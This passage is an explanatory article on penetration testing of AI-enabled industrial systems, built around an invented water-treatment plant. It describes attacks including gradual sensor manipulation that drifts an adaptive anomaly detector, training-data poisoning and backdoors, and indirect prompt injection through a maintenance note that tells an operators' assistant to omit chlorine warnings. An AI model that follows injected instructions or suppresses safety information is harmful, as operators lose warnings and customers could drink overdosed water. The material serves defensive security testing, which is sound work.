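# Penetration testing of AI-enabled and adaptive industrial and IoT systems

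## Penetration tests, industrial control and learned components

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to defeat a system's security, under agreed rules, to show what a real attacker could achieve. The practice took shape in the 1970s, when the US government sent "tiger teams" to break into its own shared computers. Testers developed most of their methods on office networks and, later, websites. They now also work on operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and run physical processes such as water treatment or power generation. Many industrial plants now have learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by an engineer. These components detect faults, advise operators or set controls, and some keep changing after installation. Testers of these plants need some knowledge of control engineering and machine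 learning as well as the usual security skills.

### From authorisation to report

Much of what a penetration tester does would be a crime without permission, so the client and testers should sign an agreement beforehand. Creasey (2017), in *A guide for running an effective Penetration Testing programme*, lists what it should cover: which systems are in and out of scope, which kinds of test are ruled out (often denial of service, meaning attempts to overload or crash a system), who will do the work and when, who is liable, and what re-testing will follow. The client also warns its operations staff, who might otherwise report the test as a real attack. For British public bodies and critical infrastructure, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a scheme, described in *CHECK penetration testing*, under which companies it has assured carry out the tests.

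The scope of a penetration test defines where the testers may go, and the threat model defines the access, knowledge, capabilities and goals of the attacker they imitate. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) argue that a useful test determines whether an attacker with particular capabilities, access and constraints can reach particular goals, not whether a system is secure in the abstract. For example, a plant may withstand an attack by a stranger on the internet but be quickly compromised by a maintenance contractor with a valid login.

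The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standard reference since 2008, divides penetration testing into four phases. Planning covers the rules, the goals and management's approval, and involves no contact with the system. During discovery, the testers find out which machines and services exist, then check them against databases of known vulnerabilities and their own experience. In the attack phase, they try to exploit what they have found. A successful exploit usually gives them a little more access or information rather than immediate full control, so they return to discovery. Most tests involve combining several modest weaknesses into something serious. Reporting runs alongside the other phases, from the test plan through the daily logs to a final document that rates each weakness and recommends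 a remedy.

The client also chooses how much to tell the testers. In a black-box test they receive no information about the target. In a grey-box test they get limited information or access, such as an ordinary user's login, and in a white-box test they get everything, including network maps and time with the developers. Most clients choose grey-box or white-box tests, according to Creasey, who considers the term "black-box" a little misleading because a determined attacker may learn nearly as much as an insider through reconnaissance. White-box tests imitate an attack less faithfully but waste less of the testers' paid time. Researchers use the same terms for access to a learned model. Someone with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs, while someone with white-box access has the model's internal parameters.

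Penetration tests differ from vulnerability scans and audits, though people often confuse them. A vulnerability scan automatically searches for known weaknesses, such as missing patches, and lists them. According to the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a penetration test goes on to exploit the weaknesses to see how far an attacker could get and which business process would suffer. An audit compares records and controls with set criteria; one definition in NIST's *audit* glossary entry describes an independent review to ensure compliance with established policies and procedures. For example, if a waterworks has a radio gateway that runs outdated software, a scan will flag the version number, and an audit will show that the works has broken its own patching policy. Only a penetration test can establish whether somebody in the car park can use that gateway to change what goes into the water.

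The evidence a penetration test adds is limited because testers, unlike attackers, keep to the law, the agreed scope and a set number of days. A clean report shows only that these testers, with the access and time they had, found no way in. NIST also considers testing less likely than document review to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration, and advises combining the two.

### The control loop

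The running example is an invented water-treatment plant that disinfects drinking water with chlorine. Its operational objective is to keep chlorine in the water leaving the plant between 0.5 and 2.0 milligrams per litre. These figures are also invented and are not legal limits. Below the range, germs may survive, and far enough above it, the water may harm the people who drink it. An operational objective is any outcome or limit that a system must preserve, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues redefine penetration in terms of such objectives.

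The plant holds its chlorine level with a control loop, which NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes as a sensor, a controller and an actuator working on a physical process. A sensor in the outlet pipe measures the chlorine and sends a number, say 0.8, by radio to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs control logic and commands actuators. Engineers call each repetition a scan, which is unrelated to a vulnerability scan. A typical PLC begins its scan by copying every input into memory. It then runs its program on those copies, writes the results to its outputs, handles communications and self-checks, and starts again, often within a few hundredths of a second. One output sets the speed of the actuator, a dosing pump, which adds more or less chlorine. The treated water reaches the sensor some minutes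 later, and the PLC uses the new reading to adjust the pump again.

This basic cycle does not check whether the copied number matches the actual chlorine level in the water. If the sensor sends 0.8 when the true value is 2.5, a PLC that is working correctly will add chlorine.

How much it adds depends on the control law. A common one is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which starts from the error e, the gap between the level the operators want (the set point) and the level the sensor measures. With a set point of 1.0 and a reading of 0.8, e is 0.2. The pump speed u is then

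u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error accumulated over time and the third to how fast the error is changing. The three gains, Kp, Ki and Kd, set the strength of each response. If they are too low, the chlorine level recovers slowly from a disturbance. If they are too high, the pump overshoots and the level swings up and down. This is a real danger here because minutes pass before the sensor detects the pump's effect. In an ordinary plant, an engineer chooses the gains at installation and rarely revisits them.

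Operators work outside the fast control loop. They use a screen called a human-machine interface to watch the readings, change set points and adjust the controller's parameters, and they can take over manually if the automation fails.

### The plant network

Plant engineers commonly arrange this equipment by the Purdue model, which has levels running from the pipes and pumps to the company's offices. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from six other countries, lists typical uses of AI at each level.

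| Purdue level | Equipment | Established or potential uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens, supervisory control software | Early signs of equipment faults, with alerts to operators |
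| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past readings), production management systems | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office and corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for workflow, threat detection across plant and office data |

Network staff also use the levels to decide where to put barriers. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to a PLC at level 1. It also suggests a buffer network, or demilitarised zone, as a boundary between segments. Some plants go further and install a one-way gateway, which lets data out but not in.

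Connected devices fit this stack less neatly. The industrial internet of things consists of sensors, instruments and machines that use an internet connection, and engineers usually describe it in three tiers instead of six levels. On the first tier, the edge, devices join a short-range network, often wireless, that ends at a gateway. The gateway sends their data over a corporate network, a private link across the public internet or a mobile-phone connection to the second tier, a platform that stores and analyses the data on site or in the cloud. Business applications on the third tier use the results and can send commands back down. A radio sensor belongs to level 0 by function, but its gateway may connect to a supplier's cloud and bypass all the levels between. Some vendors now sell OT devices with built-in AI, and CISA notes that these may need an internet connection to work.

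Office security programmes usually put confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability. For OT, NIST puts safety first and availability second, with integrity and confidentiality behind them. Safety here concerns whether the process can injure people or damage property. "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable", according to NIST's guide. Availability ranks so high because many industrial processes run continuously, and staff may have to schedule a stoppage days or weeks ahead. The equipment also stays in use longer than office equipment, for 10 to 15 years and sometimes more than 20, and much of it lacks the memory or computing power to run security software.

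The guide is not quite consistent about which priority comes second. Its executive summary mentions integrity alongside availability, which seems the better ordering for a plant that doses a chemical according to sensor readings, since a false reading can do as much harm as a missing one. Under either ordering, the priorities also matter to testers, because an exploit that crashes its target could cause an accident in a plant, rather than just the nuisance it would be in an office.

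### Learned components that stay put and learned components that change

Up to level 3, the learned components are mostly predictive models. A typical example is an anomaly detector, which learns from past data what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when new readings depart from it. Large language models, which generate answers to questions in ordinary language, are mostly used in the offices, on data exported from the plant. Developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same question can produce different answers, and some of those answers will be plausible but false. For that reason, CISA and its partners say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. They also advise limiting any active control by AI without a person in the loop.

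It matters just as much to a tester whether a component will change over time. A fixed model keeps the parameters it had at installation until somebody replaces it, but the plant around it can change. A new pump or water source can produce data unlike anything in the training set, which makes the model less accurate. This is called drift, a change over time in the data or process that makes a model's earlier performance a poor guide to its present performance.

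With a periodically retrained model, staff gather recent data every month or year, train a new version and install it. Between releases, the model behaves like a fixed one. Each release has a date and a version number, so someone can check the new model before it goes live.

An online learner updates its own parameters from live data after each reading, rather than in releases. A simple anomaly detector of this kind might keep a running average m of the chlorine level and raise an alarm whenever a new reading x falls too far from m. After each reading it replaces m with (1 − a)·m + a·x, where a is a small number that sets how fast it learns. If a is 0.01, a single odd reading moves the average by only one hundredth of the gap between them. But if the readings settle at a new level close enough to the old one to raise no alarm, the average moves about 63 per cent of the way there after a hundred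 readings (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and the range the detector accepts as normal moves with it. The average shifts in the same way whether the cause is a change of season or a failing sensor.

A self-tuning controller also learns as it runs, but it acts on the process as well as monitoring it. It uses recent data to estimate how strongly and quickly the chlorine level responds to the pump, then computes new gains from that estimate. This is useful because chlorine decays faster in warm water, so gains that suit January may be wrong in July. Learning incorrectly is riskier for a controller than for a detector, because it results in a wrong dose rather than a missed alarm, and the controller then learns from the water's response to that dose.

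An adaptive system changes its own parameters, model or structure while it operates, as online learners and self-tuning controllers do. A periodically retrained model is not adaptive in this sense, because people decide when it changes.

### The learned parts of the invented plant

The invented plant has three learned components, and two of them are adaptive. Its chlorine sensors send their readings by radio to a gateway, which passes them to the PLC that runs the PID loop. On a supervisory computer at level 2, a self-tuning program recalculates the gains every hour and writes them into the PLC without human approval, which the CISA guidance would not readily allow. An anomaly detector on the same computer compares chlorine, water flow and pump speed with a learned pattern, alerts the operators when the readings diverge from it, and updates the pattern with every reading.

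The third component is a language-model assistant that runs in a supplier's cloud. Operators reach it through the office network. It uses exported readings and maintenance notes to answer questions such as why the dose rose overnight. The assistant has no connection through which it could command the PLC, but an operator who trusts its answer can still change the set point at the screen.

All three depend on the same chlorine sensors. A wrong reading goes into the PLC's next scan, the detector's baseline of normal behavior and the tuner's next set of gains. Once the historian exports the reading, it also goes into the data the assistant uses for its answers.

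## What counts as a successful penetration

Testers of ordinary computer systems usually succeed by taking control of something they have no right to control. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* includes one definition about weaknesses that testers can exploit "to compromise the application, its data, or its environment resources", and others that mention defeating a system's security features or gaining more access. A typical report therefore lists resources such as an operator's account, an engineer's laptop, or the historian's database.

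This criterion fits much of the invented water plant. If testers log in to the supervisory computer and rewrite the PLC's gains, nobody will dispute that they have penetrated it. But somebody could push the chlorine out of range without taking over anything. Suppose a contractor interferes with the small stream of water that reaches the outlet sensor, so that the sensor measures 1.0 milligrams per litre while the water leaving the plant contains 2.2. The sensor is working, the radio message is genuine, and the PLC runs the right program on the number it receives. Customers would be drinking overdosed water, but an investigator who checked the accounts, software and network traffic would find nothing wrong.

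*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes a similar attack on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. The attacker raises the readings of a tank's level sensor while the real level stays the same. The controller accepts the readings, so it keeps a pump running until the tank is empty, and the pump may burn out. That attacker changes the readings electronically, which arguably compromises data in NIST's sense. The paper also allows for physical tampering with a sensor, which need not involve a computer.

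In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) list eleven kinds of deliberate attack on learned components and judge that in seven of them the attacker does not violate access or authorisation in the traditional sense. The seven include evasion, in which the attacker alters the inputs of a trained model so that it gives a wrong output, and poisoning, in which the attacker alters the data a model learns from to change its behaviour. In one of their poisoning examples, researchers attacked a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Adding malicious samples at a rate of 8 per cent changed the dose by about 75 per cent for half the patients. An attacker needs no special privileges for this, only a way to contribute data, but in a plant that may itself require a break-in, for instance to the historian.

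NIST's definitions already covered more than resources. NIST defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) uses "integrity violation" for deliberate interference that makes a model misperform against its intended objectives. Neither definition specifies when manipulating a model counts as penetrating a plant, and a detector can misperform for hours without affecting the water.

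*Penetration Testing Artificial Intelligence* (Tjoa, Buttinger and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing such systems by combining risk management, adversarial machine learning and ordinary penetration testing. Risk management is used to analyse business risk, existing controls and the attacker's business case. Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models, provides tests of the algorithm and of what it has learned. Ordinary penetration testing, in which the paper includes the manipulation of sensor data, covers the rest of the system.

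Tjoa and colleagues expect testers to treat a neural network as a black box, because people can rarely explain in detail why it made a decision. Testers feed it random inputs, extreme values or values close to normal ones and look for unwanted results. If the model learns from past decisions, they should also attack the data behind it, on the assumption that a real attacker may have some of that data or a working copy of the system. The proposal, a first draft, gives no rule for deciding which unwanted results count as a penetration.

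### A definition based on behaviour

In July 2026, Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed such a rule. They count an AI-enabled system as penetrated when, under an explicit threat model, there is a "feasible induction of AI-governed behavior" that defeats at least one operational objective. This means that an attacker with stated access can make the learned part of the system behave in a way that defeats one of the system's purposes. Taking over a computer is still one way to do this, and they expect it to remain the most important way in many systems.

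Here, an AI-enabled system is one whose learned models materially influence operational outcomes. A plant whose only model forecasts next year's electricity bill would not qualify. Operational objectives can be hard constraints, such as never carrying out a destructive action without human approval, or thresholds and probabilities. The client should define them before the test, because the same behaviour may matter in one plant and not in another.

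AI-governed behaviour includes a model's output and whatever the rest of the system does because of that output. At the water plant, this includes the absence of an alarm from the detector and the resulting lack of manual intervention.

The attacker reaches this behaviour through an influence path, a feasible sequence of actions that changes how the system behaves. Feasibility depends on the threat model. Changing a model's parameters is feasible for an attacker who has broken into the supplier's model repository, but not for one who can only query the model.

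Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a model's mistake as penetration only if an attacker with feasible capabilities induces it and it violates an operational objective. They reject "the model was fooled" as a finding because it is too vague to establish either condition. Requiring an attacker to induce the mistake separates penetration from ordinary model failure, since learned models make many mistakes unaided because of noise, thin training data or drift.

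Read strictly, the definition excludes some attacks on control loops because it requires the behaviour to be AI-governed. A PID controller with fixed gains and no learned model would also overdose the water if an attacker made its sensor under-read. The conventional criterion may exclude that attack too if the attacker touched no computer. The new definition also excludes the theft of customer records from the plant's offices, although Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe conventional penetration as a special case of their definition. It is more accurate to treat the new definition as an addition to the conventional criterion. Testers of a plant should report any attack that defeats an operational objective, and then state how much the learned components contributed.

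### Six steps at the water plant

Allahbakhsh and colleagues work backwards from the purpose of the system, whereas conventional testers often start from a list of machines and look for ways in. Their six steps are to define the operational objectives, map the AI-governed behaviour, identify the influence surfaces, set failure criteria, run scenarios and report the evidence.

They illustrate these steps with an assistant in a security operations centre, where staff watch for attacks on an organisation's network. An outsider with no login plants text in a webpage or log entry that the assistant will later read. If the assistant treats the text as an instruction, it may play down a serious incident. The example shows how to set up a test, but it is not a field trial and has no measured success rate, so it provides no evidence on whether two teams using the workflow at the same site would reach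 the same verdict.

The water plant can go through the same steps. All its figures, including the test results, are invented.

The testers and the client first define the objective. "The water should be safe" is too vague to test. The plant already has a chlorine range of 0.5 to 2.0 milligrams per litre, but the testers also need to know where to measure the level and how long it may stay outside the range. They agree that the level in the water leaving the plant may be outside the range for no more than ten minutes at a time, as measured by a separate instrument that the attacker cannot reach. Without that instrument, the false reading sent to the PLC would also mislead the testers.

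Next the testers identify the AI-governed behaviour relevant to this objective, in this case the tuning program's gains, the detector's alerts and the assistant's advice to operators. They can leave out any output that never affects the process or the people running it.

The influence surfaces depend on who is attacking. In this threat model, the attacker is a maintenance contractor who can reach the outlet sensor and submit maintenance notes, but has no login for the PLC, the gateway or the supervisory computer. The sensor feeds all three learned components, and the notes feed only the assistant. The supervisory computer would be the obvious target for an attacker already inside the plant network, because its tuning program can write to the PLC. Tjoa and colleagues include the attacker's business case, but this workflow has no separate step for it. Testers who find more surfaces than they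 have time to test could use the business case to choose among them.

The failure criteria define what behaviour counts as a violation, and the testers set them partly from the control law. Because of its integral term, the PLC keeps adjusting the pump until the reading equals the set point of 1.0. If the sensor under-reads by an amount b, the true level settles at about 1.0 + b. An error of 0.5 leaves the water at 1.5, well inside the range, while an error of 1.2 takes it to 2.2. The testers grade a raised level inside the range as minor. An excursion is more serious if it triggers an alert and operators correct it within ten minutes, and most serious if it lasts longer and triggers no alert.

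The testers connect the plant's control software to a simulated process so the tests don't affect customers' water. They first do 20 runs without interference, and the chlorine stays in range every time. In the next 20 runs, they gradually increase the sensor's error to 1.2. The detector's learned pattern shifts as the pump speeds up, and in 17 of these runs the chlorine level exceeds 2.0 for more than ten minutes without an alert.

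The testers then repeat the attack with the detector's pattern frozen, and the detector raises an alert in all 20 runs, early enough for an operator to take over manually. The comparison shows that the detector's learning contributed to the failure, which the overdose alone would not have shown. The tuning program contributes little to the failure because it estimates how much the reading changes when the pump speed changes, and a nearly steady error barely affects that estimate.

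The last step is the report. Allahbakhsh and colleagues set out nine elements as the minimum evidence for a penetration.

| Element | Entry for the invented plant |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Contractor with physical access to the outlet sensor and no login for any control equipment |
| Operational objective | Chlorine between 0.5 and 2.0 mg/l in water leaving the plant, with no excursion over ten minutes |
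| Influence surface | The water that reaches the outlet sensor |
| Adversarial scenario | The sensor's under-reading grows gradually to 1.2 mg/l |
| Induced behaviour | The detector adapts to the higher pump speed and raises no alert |
| Objective violation | The separate instrument shows more than 2.0 mg/l for over ten minutes, and no operator intervenes |
| Reproducibility evidence | 17 of 20 runs, against none of 20 at baseline; software versions, water flow and the detector's starting pattern |
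| Operational impact | Overdosed water reaches customers |
| Remediation guidance | Protect the sensor, add a second one elsewhere, and limit how far the detector's pattern may move |

The reproducibility entry needs more detail than it does in a conventional report, where the same steps normally produce the same result. Allahbakhsh and colleagues do not specify how many trials a claim needs, and they warn that a finding may no longer hold once the system changes.

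### Five possible outcomes

The finding in the table is a confirmed penetration, the strongest of five outcomes that Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish. Small changes to the plant or the attacker would produce the other four.

Suppose the plant had a second outlet sensor, and the attack worked only while that sensor was out for cleaning. The testers would then report a conditional penetration, and the remedy might just be a rule about when to clean the sensor. If instead the contractor could make the sensor under-read by only 0.5, the true level would settle at 1.5. This is behavioural susceptibility, because the attacker influences the system but violates no objective. It may call for closer monitoring or further tests.

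If the detector missed a real excursion and the testers found no feasible way for an attacker to cause the miss, they would record a non-security model failure and pass it to the engineers who maintain the model. The remaining outcome, no observed penetration under the tested threat model, covers only what the testers tried.

The line between confirmed and conditional penetration is unclear because every result depends on some conditions. Even the 17 successful runs depended on the detector's starting pattern. The conditions are more useful than the label to a client deciding what to fix.

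### Cases near the boundary

Deposits can build up on a sensor until it under-reads by 1.2. This may cause the same overdose as in the test, and the detector may again raise no alarm, but it is not a penetration because no attacker induced it. Testers can easily tell the difference because they know what they did to the sensor. After a real incident, investigators may never find out whether deposits or a contractor caused the error, and the plant needs the same repair either way. A natural fault is also a useful lead for testers, who can check whether an attacker could reproduce it.

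Unusual weather can have a similar effect. After a heavy storm, river water may carry more organic matter, which uses up chlorine faster, and the tuning program may choose gains that let the level swing out of range. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify failures in unfamiliar conditions as unintended and call them "distributional shifts". In the 2026 scheme, this would be a non-security model failure.

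An error of 0.7 is harmless on a calm day, when the true level settles at 1.7, but an attacker who waits for the storm could use the same error to push the swinging level past 2.0. The testers could report that as a conditional penetration if they showed that the water stayed in range in the same storm without the interference.

A misled operator is a harder case because a person makes the final decision. Suppose the contractor submits a misleading maintenance note, and the assistant relies on it when telling an operator that the outlet sensor reads far too high. The operator then raises the set point to 2.2. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count this as an indirect violation because the model materially contributed to the failure by shaping human judgement. To claim such a violation, testers need a record of what the operator saw and some reason to think the operator would otherwise have left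 the set point alone. If no operator follows the assistant's bad advice, testers have found only a susceptibility.

The operator's approval is a safeguard that can fail. It is stronger when the operator has independent evidence and enough time and authority to challenge the assistant. If the contractor had telephoned with the same false story, the attack would have been social engineering, which NIST recognised in 2008 as a possible part of a penetration test.

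A safety interlock can also stop an attack. It shuts down equipment when a measurement passes a limit, whatever the controller commands. Suppose the plant had an interlock with its own chlorine sensor that cut off the dosing pump at 1.9. The contractor's attack would no longer take the level above 2.0, so the testers would record a susceptibility. Allahbakhsh and colleagues accept a lower severity where such downstream controls reliably prevent a violation.

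But the testers should let the scenario continue. If the pump stays off, the chlorine will eventually fall below 0.5, which violates the objective's lower limit. The plant could avoid that by shutting off the water supply, but the attacker may have wanted to interrupt the supply, and the agreed objective covers only chlorine. An interlock that relied on the same outlet sensor would not trip.

### Objections

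Some engineers will see the definition as a new label for safety testing. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2017) calls the security of cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical processes, "first and foremost a safety problem". Engineers who have already analysed the hazard of overdosing may wonder what a penetration test adds.

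Penetration testing adds an opponent who can choose when things go wrong. If two independent sensors each under-read on one day in a thousand, both will do so on about one day in a million, but an attacker who can reach both can make them under-read on the same day. Robustness testing leaves a different gap. It can show that a model gives wrong answers to altered inputs without showing that an attacker could supply those inputs or that the plant would be harmed. The objection is still right about much of the practical work. Safety engineers and penetration testers can share the simulated process and the failure limits, and if a plant has a hazard analysis, the test objectives should come from it.

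A more serious weakness is that the client chooses the objectives, and a client who wants a clean report could keep the list short. At the invented plant, an attack that blinds the detector without changing the chlorine level does not count as a penetration. If the client had also required an alert within five minutes of any excursion, the same attack would count as soon as the detector missed an excursion.

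Clients have always had this power, since testers set their goals with management's approval in an ordinary test too. Objectives that the client fixes and publishes beforehand can at least be criticised, and testers can still report a susceptibility where no objective covers the behaviour. These points only partly answer the concern, because administrator access means much the same thing in any two companies, while a violated objective may not. Allahbakhsh and colleagues themselves list the specification of objectives as an open research problem and call such objectives "partly normative". Where they exist, legal limits and hazard analyses give a plant a firmer basis for its objectives than the client's own wishes.

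The scope of a test could also become endless. If anything that influences a model is a possible way in, a tester could justify examining every sensor, document and supplier. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* acknowledges that the boundaries of AI systems are fuzzy and can change, which complicates planning. It recommends setting bounds on behaviour and testing them, since nobody can enumerate every possible input.

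The 2026 definition narrows the work further by requiring each path to be feasible for a stated attacker and lead to a stated objective. The written authorisation can narrow it again. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the authorisation to specify which behaviours testers may challenge and how, including whether they may manipulate sensor inputs or poison test data. These limits make a test manageable but leave other attackers and objectives untested.

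Within those limits, testers must divide their time between computers and behaviour. *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (Van Tuyl, 2026) reports mostly old mistakes in new AI systems, such as excessive permissions and credentials that give too much access. The main novelty it reports is prompt injection, in which an attacker's text leads a language model to do something it should not. Van Tuyl works for a company that sells security tests, gives no counts, and describes business chatbots rather than industrial plants. Still, the point applies to the water plant, where the tuning program can write to the PLC without human approval. Anyone who stole that program's access could change the dose directly, without deceiving a sensor. Testers with only a few days should check that permission first, then the contractor and the sensor.

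## How learned models and connected devices enlarge the attack surface

The contractor in the worked example mainly used one way in, the water that reaches the outlet sensor. Other attackers have other ways in, and testers need to list them before choosing which to try. The attack surface is all the points through which an attacker with stated access can influence a system. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a NIST definition that also covers points where an attacker can only extract data. Extraction matters for learned components because someone who copies a model can rehearse attacks on the copy.

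The table divides the hypothetical water plant's attack surface into eight layers. Any plant with connected devices has the top three, and most of the other five come from learned components.

| Layer | Access an attacker needs | Possible effect on the process |
|---|---|---|
| Device hardware and firmware | Hands on the device, or control of its firmware supply | False readings or wrong pump commands until someone repairs the device |
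| Radio links and industrial protocols | Radio range, or a position on the plant network | Forged or altered readings and commands |
| Gateways and cloud services | A stolen login, or a service exposed to the internet | Interference with many devices at once |
| Training data and model stores | Write access to the historian or model files, or a way to contribute data | A model that makes wrong decisions after its next training or installation |
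| Live model inputs | Influence over what a sensor or camera picks up | A missed alarm or wrong setting while the interference lasts |
| Update channel | The supplier's account or signing key | An attacker's program running as if it were genuine |
| Feedback that drives adaptation | Repeated influence over live readings | Settings that stay wrong after the attacker has stopped |
| Operators' assistant | A way to add text to something it reads | Bad advice that an operator follows |

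The access column shows which layers to include in a particular test. For example, someone in another country cannot touch the outlet pipe but may be able to reach the gateway's login page.

### Devices, radio links and gateways

An attacker with physical access to a sensor or controller may be able to replace its firmware, the built-in software that runs it. Old firmware is a common weakness because plants keep equipment for a long time. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026) mentions that Siemens S7-1500 controllers with firmware older than version 1.8.3 accept genuine messages that an attacker has recorded and resent. Siemens has fixed the flaw, but only plants that installed the new firmware are protected. Some equipment will never receive a fix. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026)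 names five large indoor-farming companies that declared bankruptcy in 2022 and 2023, leaving custom control systems with no security support.

Common industrial protocols such as Modbus and DNP3 prioritize real-time performance and, as Kim and colleagues note, offer little encryption or authentication. Without authentication, a receiver can't check who sent a message, so an attacker between two devices can change a value in transit while both devices keep operating as usual. On a laboratory network, Sánchez Collado replaced the data passing between a PLC and a simulated solar installation with zeros without changing the messages' structure. A radio link can give an attacker this position from outside the site. LoRa, a low-power radio used with industrial devices, has a range of several kilometres.

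A gateway exposes more than a single sensor does because it carries traffic from many sensors. *AIRO* (2026) describes how sensors and controllers now share data with dashboards, analytics platforms, remote maintenance tools and edge computers near the equipment. Each connection needs an account, a key or an open port that an attacker might use. If a supplier offers a model as an online service, attackers may also be able to copy its behaviour by querying it enough times.

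### Stored data, models and updates

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists the assets of a machine-learning system, including datasets, model parameters, software libraries, access credentials and the storage that holds them. Many plants had some of these before they used AI. For instance, a plant's data historian held mainly records, so an attacker who altered them corrupted reports. Once staff train a model on those records, the attacker can also change how the plant later operates.

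An attacker can poison training data to plant a backdoor, which makes a model give a wrong answer when its input contains a hidden pattern but behave normally otherwise. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment on a model that judges whether a power system will stay stable after a disturbance. The poisoned model misjudged cases that contained the trigger but kept its ordinary accuracy, so staff who checked only its average accuracy would have approved it. In a real grid, misjudging stability could delay the disconnection of a generator and contribute to a blackout.

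Shared training lets one site affect others. In federated learning, each site trains on its own data and sends only its parameters to a server, which combines them into a common model. This keeps the data private, but a compromised site can send false parameters. Some researchers have simulated attackers who add fake participants to gain more influence over the common model. According to the study of indoor farms, neither IEC 62443, the main family of industrial security standards, nor NIST's OT guide addresses poisoning through training shared between facilities.

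A finished model also has to reach the device that will run it. Qaddoori and Ali (2023), in *An Efficient Security Model for Industrial Internet of Things (IIoT) System*, propose training an attack detector on a powerful computer and installing it on small devices that could not train it themselves. They add checks that the file comes from the claimed source and has not been altered. These checks stop an attacker from substituting another model in transit, but they would not detect a model that the supplier had unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

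At the hypothetical plant, the update channel also carries ordinary software for the supervisory computer. An attacker who controlled the channel could replace the tuning program and gain its write access to the PLC.

### Live inputs and feedback

The contractor interfered with a live input using only the sample water, and researchers have misled camera-based monitoring with stickers and laser light. If the model does not keep learning during operation, the wrong output normally stops when the interference stops.

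An adaptive model continues to train on live readings. Kim and colleagues note that an attacker can poison the model over a long period by exploiting the mechanism meant to correct for drift. The attacker does not need write access to the historian because the plant collects the false readings itself.

In a control loop, the model's output changes the process that produces its next input. Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026), in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, argue that weaknesses spread from perception to decisions to physical action, and that feedback affects how the failure develops. Their argument is mostly conceptual. Their experiments tested attacks on image classifiers and did not measure this spread in a plant.

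Some systems also let operators choose how much a program may do without approval. The study of indoor farms treats this setting as a new route for privilege escalation. An attacker who raised the level of autonomy would gain authority that the operators had withheld. In the invented plant, the tuning program already has that authority.

### Hidden instructions for the operators' assistant

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a language model will later read. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) gives documents, web pages and the outputs of software tools as examples. The attacker does not have to log in to the assistant or type into its chat window. At the invented plant, the attacker would only need permission to submit a maintenance note.

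The attack is possible because the model receives the operator's question, the supplier's instructions and the retrieved notes together as text, so it may follow a sentence in a note as if the operator had written it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls this an "authority mismatch" because the outside content influences the system even though its source has no legitimate authority to direct it.

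The contractor's misleading note about the outlet sensor was a different attack from a note that tells the assistant to leave chlorine warnings out of its summaries. The false claim about the sensor might also deceive a human reader, who would probably find the instruction suspicious. Testers should try both attacks because the remedies differ. Operators can check a false claim against another instrument, but they will not know there is anything to check if the assistant omits a warning.

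*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) considers language models that turn existing industrial documents into new ones, such as compliance records. It warns that injected instructions could suppress or falsify information that later technical work relies on. It also reports finding no earlier literature that directly examined such attacks on industrial documents.

Most measurements therefore come from other settings. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports attack success rates above 60 per cent on two earlier benchmarks and between 50 and 80 per cent in tests of coding assistants. The benchmark figures describe older models, and a coding assistant that can run commands differs greatly from an assistant that answers questions about chlorine. Neither set of figures gives the probability that an attack on a particular plant would succeed.

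The hypothetical assistant can affect the water only through an operator. This would change if the supplier let it open work orders or adjust set points. An injected instruction could then lead it to misuse permissions it had been granted, and the access controls would not detect the misuse.

### A path across several layers

A minor weakness in one layer can become serious when another layer starts to depend on that layer's data. Suppose a wireless thermometer without authentication feeds only a corridor display. A forged temperature would mislead a few passers-by. If engineers later install a program that sets a water supply's chlorine dose partly from that temperature, the same forgery would change how much chlorine enters the water. A vulnerability scan of the thermometer would give the same result before and after the program was installed.

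The invented plant's outlet sensor is already part of a control loop. If its radio messages carry no authentication and somebody in the car park can replace them, adding a fixed error to the readings would cause the same overdose as in the contractor's test and again leave the tuning program almost unaffected.

But suppose the forged readings show only 40 per cent of each real movement away from the set point of 1.0 milligrams per litre. If the true level rises to 1.5, the PLC receives 1.2. The tuning program calculates that chlorine responds weakly to the pump, and at its next hourly run it multiplies the gains by 1/0.4, or 2.5, to compensate.

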